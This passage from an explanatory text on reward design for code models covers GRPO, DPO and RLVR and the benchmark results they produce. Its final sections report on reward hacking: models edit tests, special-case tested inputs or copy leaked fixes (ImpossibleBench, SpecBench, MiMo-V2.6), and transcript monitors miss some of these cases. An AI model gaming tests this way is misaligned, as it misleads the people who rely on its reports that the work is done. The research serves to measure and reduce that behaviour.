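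The consistent direction of the change is more convincing than that p-value. If training had no effect and each programmer were equally likely to do better or worse, at least nine of ten would move in the same direction only about 2% of the time. The p-value is probably borderline because the size of the increase varied so much from person to person. Both calculations cover only the error rate with this one trained model, so they can't show how much the result would change if the team trained the model again from a different random start.

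The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. For each task, the team took 200 questions on which the starting and trained models were both right or both wrong, balanced between the two. They added 50 on which only one model was right. They then reweighted the answers to estimate what evaluators would have done on an ordinary mix of questions. This suits a small budget because judging the same questions before and after training removes much of the noise. But it makes the approval and error rates depend on the weights as well as on the evaluators' verdicts.

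The false positive rate needs no such weights, but it uses only the questions that both models got wrong, or about 100 of the 250 if the balance was even. If the verdicts are independent, the 18.3-point increase for programs has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 5 to 32 points. The follow-up with the correctness reward covered only 160 questions, so it had even fewer wrong programs to judge. That is enough to support the finding that evaluators were misled much less with thorough tests than with weak ones, but not to estimate the difference precisely.

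The experiments also used models with only 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, and evaluators of roughly equal skill. A more capable model would solve more of the problems, so evaluators would see fewer wrong programs that they could mistake for correct ones. But its remaining mistakes might be subtler and harder to find in ten minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't test larger models or professional programmers, so their study can't show which effect would be larger.

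## Training code models on test results

Wen and colleagues' model became more accurate when they rewarded it only for passing tests, about 34 per program. Developers now train on test results at a much larger scale, often after preference tuning, and some have published scores from each stage. Models trained this way usually improve at mathematics and programming, though not on every benchmark, and their chat scores sometimes fall.

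### From a test result to an update

Developers commonly use GRPO, which stands for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes $G$ programs for the same problem, and an isolated computer runs each one against the tests. Each program gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average to get the program's *advantage*:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

If two of eight programs pass, the average reward is 0.25. The passing programs have an advantage of 0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. The update makes every token of a passing program more likely and every token of a failing program less likely. It doesn't identify the faulty line, so the correct lines in a failing program also become less likely. Over many samples, the tokens that appear mostly in passing programs become more likely.

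A cap keeps any single update from going too far. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability the updated model gives to token $t$ of program $i$, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the program. Leaving out some technical corrections, training maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

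*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains, trained with the two limits set to 0.2 and 0.28. Once a token in a good program has become 28% more likely, or a token in a bad one 20% less likely, changing its probability further in the same direction does not improve the training objective.

The original algorithm also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A passing program then gets an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but 1 if four of the eight pass, so problems that are very hard or very easy for the model count for more. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, leaves out the division to avoid this bias, and so do Kojic and colleagues.

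Both teams also dropped the KL penalty, so the reward itself doesn't discourage the models from drifting away from their starting point. Ettinger and colleagues report that this allowed larger changes to the model without destabilising training. The exact solution to the RLHF objective assumes a penalty, so it doesn't describe these runs.

### When every program fails

If all the programs in a group fail, or all pass, they all have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no passing program, as do 85% of groups of sixteen. At a success rate of 50%, the programs all pass or all fail in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

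Developers therefore put a lot of effort into choosing problems. For the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model, the team had the starting model attempt each problem eight times and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. During training, they also discarded groups of attempts that all received the same reward and sampled new groups to replace them.

Partial credit is another way to get a signal from hard problems. *CodeRL* (2022) was an early system trained on test outcomes, and *RLTF* (2023) made the feedback more detailed by including how many tests a program passed. Mellum 2's reward for ordinary coding tasks is the fraction of tests passed. The Olmo team tried both that reward and the all-or-nothing rule.

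We can see what partial credit changes by comparing programs A, B and C from the earlier example with a fourth program, D, that crashes on every input. A and C pass all three tests, B passes two and D passes none.

| Program | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.33 |
| B, misses the last number | 0 | −0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
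| C, skips negative numbers | 1 | +0.50 | 1 | +0.33 |
| D, crashes | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.67 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the update discourages B as strongly as D, although B is nearly right. Partial credit gives B a higher reward than D. But if the model had written only programs like B and D, partial credit would reinforce B, a wrong program, while the all-or-nothing rule would change nothing. Both rules give A and C the same reward, because no test includes a negative number.

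*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey from January 2026, recommends basing the reward on execution whenever tests are available. It suggests using other signals, such as similarity to a known solution, only to supplement sparse test results, and reserving preferences for secondary goals. One system it describes, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works. This removes the incentive behind the persuasive wrong answers in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

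### Five rewards on four models

In theory, even weak tests should raise accuracy, as long as correct programs pass more often than wrong ones. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, found that the results on new problems are less dependable. (Their lead author is not the Ouyang of the InstructGPT paper.)

Researchers trained four coding models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using GRPO on 1,438 hard Python problems. They trained a separate copy of each model for each of five rewards. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write code from left to right, as most language models do. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps.

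The team tested every copy on HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python exercises), the stricter "+" versions of both, and LiveCodeBench, which uses recent problems that a model is less likely to have seen. That gives 20 scores for each reward. The table shows how many rose or fell compared with the untrained models, and the average change in percentage points.

| Reward | What it measures | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Average change |
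|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Share of tests passed | 12 | 7 | +0.2 |
| Static checking | Rating from Pylint, which inspects code without running it | 15 | 5 | +0.9 |
| Similarity | Resemblance to a reference solution | 9 | 10 | −0.8 |
| Format | Whether the reply contains code that can be extracted | 6 | 11 | −1.2 |
| Syntax | Whether the code is grammatical Python | 6 | 13 | −2.2 |

The execution reward raised Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score from 0.884 to 0.915, a gain of about five of the 164 problems. Its LiveCodeBench score fell slightly, from 0.297 to 0.291. DiffuCoder's HumanEval score fell from 0.652 to 0.591, a loss of about ten problems, even though its reward also came from running the code.

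This doesn't contradict the theory, which only describes how training changes answers to problems in the training set. A program can also earn partial credit here without being correct, so the average reward can rise without more programs being correct.

Surprisingly, static checking did slightly better than running the tests. Pylint catches undefined names and unreachable code, and gives almost every program a graded score, so the model almost always gets a training signal. Static checking was also much faster. The two left-to-right models took roughly twice as long to train with the execution reward as with the rewards that were quickest to compute.

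But Ouyang, Qian and colleagues go too far in calling static checking "consistently superior" for the three models other than Qwen2.5-Coder. Seed-Coder's scores with the two rewards never differed by more than 0.6 points, and Dream-Coder did better with execution on two of the five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Coder lost about five HumanEval problems with static checking and gained about five with the execution reward.

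Differences this small may be due to chance, since the team ran each training configuration with only one random seed. In an additional experiment on easy problems, Qwen2.5-Coder also reached 0.915 on HumanEval when the reward checked only whether the reply contained extractable code. That reward doesn't measure correctness, so the identical score with the execution reward is weak evidence that training on test results improved the model's programming.

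DiffuCoder's HumanEval score dropped to 0.476 when the team added the format reward to the execution reward. Introducing the rewards one at a time, from easiest to hardest, brought the score back up to as much as 0.646, almost the untrained model's level.

The study shows that a reward tied to correctness doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. Because none of the five rewards came from human preferences, it can't show whether tests work better than raters.

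### Preferences and tests compared

A fair comparison of human feedback and test results as training signals must use the same algorithm for both, because the algorithm alone can change the outcome. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained code models with PPO and with DPO, using program correctness as the signal for both. On APPS, PPO improved the models, with larger gains for larger models, while repeated rounds of DPO failed to improve on supervised fine-tuning at any size.

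On a harder set of contest problems, the DPO model solved nothing after one pass through the data and often wrote meaningless code. If Xu and colleagues had trained the DPO model on human choices and the PPO model on tests, human feedback would have seemed to cause the poor result. A developer who compares ordinary DPO with RLVR could likewise blame the training signal for a failure caused by the algorithm.

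DPO can also raise coding scores, however. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues built preference pairs without asking anyone to choose between answers. They took the preferred answer from a strong 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a weak 0.6-billion-parameter model. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 67.0 on LiveCodeBench, DPO on these pairs raised the score to 72.6, while supervised training on the strong model's answers alone lowered it to 55.1.

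The preferred answers were the same in both cases, so their content alone can't explain the drop. The team suspects that the strong model's answers were worse than those the Olmo model had already learned from. Imitating them made the model worse, while contrasting them with much worse answers taught it what to avoid.

In another experiment, the team started from one 7-billion-parameter SFT model and applied DPO, RLVR or both:

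| Training | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 88.2 | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 91.4 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 87.9 | 70.7 | 77.4 |
| SFT, then DPO and RLVR | 89.9 | 73.4 | 77.9 |

DPO improved both programming scores more than RLVR did. But the DPO stage contrasted answers from a strong and a weak model, rather than answers that raters liked and disliked. The strong model scores 89.6 on LiveCodeBench and the weak one 34.4, so the strong model's code is much more likely to be correct. Only about 22% of the problems in the RLVR stage were code, and the rest covered mathematics, instruction following and chat. Each row comes from a single evaluation run.

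### Choices that raised chat scores and lowered code scores

The Olmo team's experiments with a language-model judge are closer to ordinary preference tuning. The judge rates several answers to a prompt, and its ratings determine the preferred and rejected answers in each pair. The team applied DPO with different sets of pairs to another 7-billion-parameter SFT model. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, with an adjustment for length.

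| Preference pairs | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 69.3 | 17.9 | 65.5 | 23.8 |
| Judged pairs from the earlier OLMo 2 project | 73.7 | 12.7 | 71.3 | 35.2 |
| New judged pairs, mostly from capable models | 71.5 | 14.7 | 72.2 | 47.5 |
| The same method, with weak models added and the worst answer rejected | 75.2 | 19.1 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| Strong model against weak model | 73.9 | 22.0 | 79.1 | 46.1 |
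| Judged pairs and strong-against-weak pairs together | 74.1 | 21.1 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

Training on the new judged pairs doubled the chat score but lowered the LiveCodeBench score by about three points. Critics of RLHF describe this pattern, though the same training raised scores on HumanEval+ and MATH. When the team changed how it picked the rejected answers, the LiveCodeBench score rose above its starting level and the chat score barely changed. DPO could therefore improve chat without lowering the LiveCodeBench score.

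Ettinger and colleagues think the first version failed because both answers in a pair were usually good, with little meaningful contrast between them. If two programs are equally correct, the judge must choose on some other basis, and the team notes that such judges tend to prefer longer answers. When the rejected answer is clearly bad, the preferred one is more likely to have won on quality.

When the team increased the share of coding prompts in the preference data, scores on coding tests went down. The subject of a prompt seems to matter less than how its two answers differ. A model chose between the answers, and a human rater might have chosen differently.

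A developer could try to combine both signals by showing a judge each program's output. This made most of the judges that Zhuo and colleagues tested better at predicting human votes, but the accuracy of InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, which would make it a poor source of rewards in this setup.

### Scores after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI trained two families of models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then RLVR. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, and the later Olmo 3 models started from the institute's own. Olmo 3 comes in "Instruct" versions, which answer directly, and "Think" versions, which reason at length first. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

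| Model | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | MATH | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.4 / 78.6 / 79.2 | – | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 65.9 / 68.7 / 68.2 | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 87.3 / 88.4 / 88.0 | – | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 78.9 / 83.3 / 83.1 | 26.3 / 49.6 / 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 93.3 / 93.9 / 92.9 | – | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 | 84.4 / 86.6 / 87.0 | 30.4 / 49.8 / 51.4 |
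| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 69.8 / 72.9 / 77.2 | 20.0 / 18.8 / 29.5 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 | 67.1 / 69.1 / 69.1 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 80.8 / 85.7 / 86.7 | 35.4 / 49.6 / 54.7 | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 | 79.0 / 81.9 / 80.9 | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 88.2 / 91.4 / 89.9 | 67.8 / 75.1 / 75.2 | 94.4 / 92.4 / 95.1 | 74.9 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 43.9 / 50.6 / 52.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 90.0 / 91.6 / 91.5 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.3 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.2 | 85.3 / 85.2 / 86.4 | 69.1 / 78.6 / 69.1 |

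The DPO stage raised 19 of the 25 scores for code, mathematics and knowledge. The largest of the six drops was 3.5 points, on MATH for the 405-billion-parameter Tülu model, and the RLVR stage then raised that score by more than DPO had lowered it. DPO also lowered the smallest Tülu model's HumanEval+ score by 2.8 points. However, the Tülu scores on this test are pass@10, so the drop could reflect less variety among the ten programs rather than a lower chance that each program works.

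Both teams' results are much more favourable to preference tuning than InstructGPT's were, partly because the teams tuned for accuracy as well as appeal. Ettinger and colleagues tried many settings, measured each resulting model on a development set of benchmarks and kept the best. A developer who discards versions that lose accuracy will report few losses. The stage-by-stage scores therefore show that preference tuning can avoid an alignment tax on these tests, but they don't show that it does so by default.

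The preferences were also synthetic. Tülu 3 used a language model's judgements of other models' answers. Olmo 3 used pairs judged this way for the Instruct models, and pairs that set a stronger model's answer against a weaker model's for both versions. Neither pipeline reproduces the conditions in which hurried people reward confident mistakes. The published stage scores also omit the base models, so they don't show whether supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy.

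RLVR raised the MATH scores of all seven models and the LiveCodeBench scores of all four models tested on that benchmark. The clearest improvement in code was in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, whose LiveCodeBench score rose from 18.8 to 29.5. HumanEval+ scores rose for three models and fell for four, and three of those four drops were a point or less.

### Whether the gains transfer

Tülu 3's RLVR stage included mathematics and instruction following but no code. HumanEval+ scores changed by +0.6, −0.4 and −1.0 points across the three model sizes, so training on mathematics had little effect on programming. The same stage raised the largest model's MATH score by more than seven points.

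Olmo 3's training covered several skills at once, so the effect of code alone can't be separated out. The Instruct model's gain on LiveCodeBench may come partly from training on mathematics or from practice in working through problems at greater length. In a separate experiment, the Olmo team applied RLVR to instruction following alone. As the model got better at following precise instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell. Mixing in other tasks, including chat graded by a language model, prevented the drop.

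Mellum 2 had no preference-tuning stage, so its scores show more clearly what RLVR adds to SFT. The training set contained about 260,000 prompts, 22% of them for code. After RLVR, the version that answers directly improved on all three coding tests, with LiveCodeBench rising from 30.9 to 37.2. But the reasoning version's LiveCodeBench score fell from 75.1 to 69.9, while its score on AIME, a mathematics contest, rose from 20.0 to 58.4.

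Kojic and colleagues don't explain why the coding score fell. The reward discouraged answers close to the length limit, and hard programming problems may need especially long reasoning, but the team didn't test whether this caused the drop. As with DiffuCoder, training on test results did not prevent a lower score on new programming problems.

### Chat, facts and refusals after RLVR

RLVR lowered the AlpacaEval score of three of the four Olmo models. The larger Instruct model's score fell by almost ten points, far more than the random variation between evaluation runs. The larger Think model scored 78.6 after DPO, 74.2 after 750 steps of RLVR and 69.1 after 2,300 steps. Between steps 750 and 2,300, its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5 to 78.1.

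These losses occurred even though the RLVR mix included chat prompts, with a language model grading the answers, to preserve chat quality. They don't necessarily mean that people would like the models less, since AlpacaEval also uses a language model as judge. Tülu 3's chat scores all rose slightly after RLVR, so this training can lower chat scores but doesn't always.

RLVR also reduced recall of obscure facts. On PopQA, which asks factual questions, many of them about little-known people and things, DPO raised every Olmo model's score and RLVR then lowered it. The smaller Instruct model scored 16.5 after SFT, 20.7 after DPO and 14.1 after RLVR. Forgetting is a plausible cause, since training on checkable mathematics and code rarely rewards recall of such facts, and the Olmo team had removed the KL penalty.

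Mellum 2's direct-answer version became less likely to refuse harmful requests, and its rate of harmful responses on the HarmBench safety test rose from 8.4% to 23.1%. Kojic and colleagues call this an alignment tax and link it to the tendency of "preference-optimization stages" to relax refusals. That explanation doesn't fit their pipeline, which had no such stage between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

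The same model also got worse at spotting questions based on a false premise, falling from 24% to 18%, although the reasoning version improved by one percentage point. A model can therefore become more likely to go along with a mistaken user even when it is trained without any reward learned from human preferences. Kojic and colleagues suggest that their training favours compliance over pushing back.

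Rewarding correct answers can also affect style. In an early run, the version of Mellum 2 meant to give brief answers began to write as if thinking aloud, repeating interjections such as "wait" and "hmm". The team then reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many such words. Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 without this change.

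### New solutions or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds.

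An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model is tested on 100 problems. On each attempt, it has a 30% chance of solving any of the first 60, a 2% chance on the next 30, and no chance on the last 10. Training raises the chance on the first 60 to 90%, but the model can no longer solve 20 of the next 30.

| | One attempt (pass@1) | 256 attempts (pass@256) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.6% | 89.8% |
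| After RLVR | 54.2% | 69.9% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but there are fewer problems it can solve at all. This can happen with GRPO because, when the model solves a problem only 2% of the time, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct program. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the model and can make the rare solutions even less likely.

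*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that the problems the base model can't solve are the ones that most require new reasoning, but they give no signal. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) likewise concludes that current RLVR mostly preserves the range of solutions a base model already has. It also cites the opposing view that this happens only where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can add much more elsewhere.

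*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) raises a different objection, that pass@k gives base models credit for correct answers reached through bad reasoning. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting a given question right at least once. When the study counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, RLVR improved the results at every number of attempts.

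This objection is weaker for code. A random guess has almost no chance of being a working program, so a base model that passes a thorough test suite on its two-hundredth attempt has probably found a real solution. If the suite is weak, though, more attempts also make it more likely that a program like C will pass.

Training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The curriculum study argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can do this. Olmo 3's DPO stage also improved AIME results with up to 32 attempts per problem, so it did more than make existing solutions more likely on the first attempt. Its preferred answers came from a stronger model, which could supply solutions that the Olmo model would rarely have found on its own. GRPO, by contrast, trains the model only on its own attempts.

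RLVR usually raises pass@1, which matters most to someone who asks for one program and uses it. Pass@k matters more to a developer who can generate hundreds of programs and test them all. That developer might do better with a less reliable but more varied model.

### Small coding models by 2026

Open models that fit on a single high-end processor now do well on tests that challenged the largest models a few years ago. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Two years later, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 89.9% on the stricter HumanEval+, and its supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version had already reached 88.2%. With so little room left for improvement, HumanEval+ is no longer a good way to compare rewards.

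Small reasoning models still differ in their scores on LiveCodeBench. In May 2026, Kojic and colleagues reported scores of 42.7% to 75.1% for six of them, counting Mellum 2 before and after RLVR separately. Mellum 2 before RLVR had the highest score. Larger models are even more capable. JetBrains lists training on whole software projects, instead of short exercises, as a next step for its own models.

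## Where test-based rewards go wrong

Program C ignores negative numbers but earned full marks because no test contained one. A model working as an agent on a whole software project has other ways to pass, since it can read and edit files, run commands and sometimes search the internet. Correct work can also fail the tests, and working code can pass them even if the project's developers would refuse to use it.

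### Passing the tests without solving the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models game their tests. It uses tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions. In the earlier exercise, for example, the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12, so no correct program could pass a test that demanded 13. Some tasks contained one altered test like this, and others kept the correct test and added a contradictory copy. The researchers told the models to follow the written description and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had broken the rules.

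The tasks came from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, in which a model repairs a reported fault in a real open-source project. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with an altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with an altered test. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote code that recognised the tested inputs or interfered with the comparison of results.

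Prompt wording made a large difference on short problems. With contradictory LiveCodeBench tests, GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest prompt also asked the model to pass every test, so a model that gamed the tests was following that instruction while breaking another. On SWE-bench, stricter wording lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%.

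Letting the model end the task by asking for human help worked better. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this cut the gaming rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but models then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that drop and stopped models from editing the tests, but it didn't stop them from writing code to fit the tests.

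These rates describe what a model does when honest work can't succeed, which is unusual. Zhong and colleagues also tested finished models, so their results don't show whether training on test results caused the behaviour, but developers who run such training do report it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, says that agents learning to repair software repeatedly found a published fix and built their patch from it. The developers responded by preparing the training environments to deal with leaked solutions and by adding examples in which the model recognises the shortcut and corrects itself.

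A copied fix may be correct, so this failure doesn't necessarily lower the accuracy of the code. But training then reinforces looking up the answer, which won't help with a fault that nobody has fixed yet. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests examine only the finished patch, not how the agent produced it. Developers can remove leaked solutions from the project's files, but an agent that chooses how to gather information may still find one elsewhere. Catching that requires reviewing the agent's actions, and such reviews miss some cases. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, language models reading the transcripts caught 86–89% of the gamed LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% of the longer SWE-bench ones.

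### Large programs with few tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for a similar problem in programs that agents write from scratch. Its 30 tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, and a hidden test would do both in the same query. The written specification already requires these combinations.

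The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. Giving agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. On tasks whose solution had more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test but failed every hidden one.

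Much of the gap could be ordinary failure, although Zhao and colleagues call all of it reward hacking. An agent that tries to build a working database but gets the interactions wrong leaves the same gap as one that never tried. Some cases were plainly gaming, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But weaker models had larger gaps, which fits honest mistakes at least as well as gaming. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, models can pass only by breaking the rules, and more capable models generally passed more often.

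The longer tasks also had fewer visible tests for their size. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of reference code, or roughly ten per thousand lines, while the long ones averaged 54 for about 45,600 lines, or roughly one per thousand. Larger programs may also be harder to get right, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of thinner testing. Either way, a developer who sees every visible test pass learns less about a large program than about a small one.

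### Correct answers that fail

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, which has 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review, with five software engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

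Some of the broken tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions, so they rejected correct programs. Others had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers chose insufficient test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The best published score on this benchmark was 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed weak tests with incorrect code, guessed an unstated detail or remembered the original fix. A training set built the same way, from old code changes and their tests, would probably have similar faults, which would affect what a model learns as well as how it scores.

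Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured false rejections in mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Of 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong, two language models agreed that 38.5% were right. The researchers read 200 of those and found only one mistake. The usual causes were answers that contained ordinary words, and differences in formatting or notation. (The figure is the share of rejected answers that were right. The share of right answers that the checker rejects is a different quantity.)

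During GRPO training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all answers on average. If two of eight answers are correct and the checker accepts only one, the accepted answer gets an advantage of +0.875. The other correct answer gets −0.125, the same as the six wrong ones, so the update makes it less likely. If the checker rejects both, the model learns nothing from that group. Early in one run, the checker accepted none of the eight answers for half of the problems. When the language models judged the answers, they found that only 35% of the problems had no correct answer.

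Xu and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, TinyV, to re-examine answers the checker had rejected. Adding it to the reward sped up learning and raised pass rates by up to 10% on a set of problems whose answers are hard to check. The team designed the set for this purpose, so the method should help most there. They also report gains on established mathematics benchmarks.

Rechecking rejected answers can only add acceptances, so it risks letting wrong answers through. According to the theory of faulty checkers, learning depends on the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong ones that do. If a rigid checker passes 60% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, the difference is 0.59. A more lenient checker that passes 95% and 5% has a difference of 0.90 and should train a model faster, despite accepting five times as many wrong answers. This calculation assumes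 that the checker's errors are random, but a model in training may learn to produce the particular kind of wrong answer that the lenient checker always accepts.

### Can models write the missing tests?

The obvious remedy for thin coverage is to write more tests, which language models can do easily. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model write 200 programs and another write 100 tests for each HumanEval+ problem, then picked the program that passed the most tests. Accuracy rose with the number of tests, especially on hard problems, even though some of the tests were wrong.

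They then trained a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests, and compared it with a reward model that scores programs without running them. Each cell lists the accuracy of a program chosen at random, then of one chosen by the reward model, then of one chosen using CodeRM-8B's tests.

| Model that wrote the programs | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6 / 62.2 / 72.0 | 49.2 / 48.4 / 66.7 |
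| Llama3-70B | 73.7 / 75.0 / 78.7 | 69.3 / 70.6 / 72.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8 / 70.1 / 78.0 | 70.5 / 66.7 / 76.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0 / 83.5 / 86.4 | 71.6 / 69.0 / 75.2 |

Generated tests outperformed the reward model in all eight comparisons, and in three of them the reward model did worse than random choice. This is some of the clearest evidence that even imperfect tests can indicate correctness better than a learned score. But Ma and colleagues used the tests to choose among finished programs. A model trained against the same tests would have many chances to learn which errors they don't catch.

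Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when unreliable tests still favour the right program. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a generated test is correct. Let $p_{01}$ be the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that it passes an incorrect one. A correct program passes exactly the correct tests, so its average lead over a wrong program is

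$$\mu=p_u(1-p_{01})-(1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If 60% of tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 40% of those and 10% of the incorrect ones, then $\mu=0.36-0.04=0.32$. With enough tests, the correct program almost certainly outscores the wrong one. Yes-or-no problems are riskier, because a wrong test and a wrong program can easily agree on the same wrong answer. If 50% of tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 50% of those and 60% of the incorrect ones, then $\mu=0.25-0.30=-0.05$, and adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to outscore the correct one.

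The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but real test writers tend to repeat the same kinds of tests. If a model never writes a test with negative numbers, program C will pass even if the model writes a thousand tests.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write programs and tests together. The reward for a test grows with the number of wrong programs it catches, provided that all the correct programs pass. Rewarding a test just because every correct program passes it would encourage tests that anything can pass. The training raised coding accuracy by 5.3% on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the accuracy of choosing the best of several programs by 9.0%. They also report that using the trained test writer to reward another model produced improvements competitive with those from trusted tests.

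Their method needs no reference solutions, but it does need some trusted tests to decide which programs count as correct, and gaps in those tests can make the rewards wrong. With the original three examples as the trusted tests, programs A and C from earlier count as correct, and B and D as wrong. A new test with an ordinary positive list that only B and D fail earns a reward of 2. B and D also fail a test with the list −3, 2, 5, but so does C. Because C counts as correct, that test earns 0, and training would discourage the one test that exposes C's hidden bug.

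### Working code that maintainers would reject

In an open-source project, a developer proposes a change as a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it. They care whether the change works, but also whether it is documented, tested, readable and consistent with the rest of the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The agent passed the tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality that the tests missed. The reviewers estimated that a passing patch needed another 26 minutes of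 human work, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the average task took a maintainer.

Four patches are a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. In a forum discussion of *METR Research Update*, a commenter added that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted and gaming tests. METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), dealt with most of these objections. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

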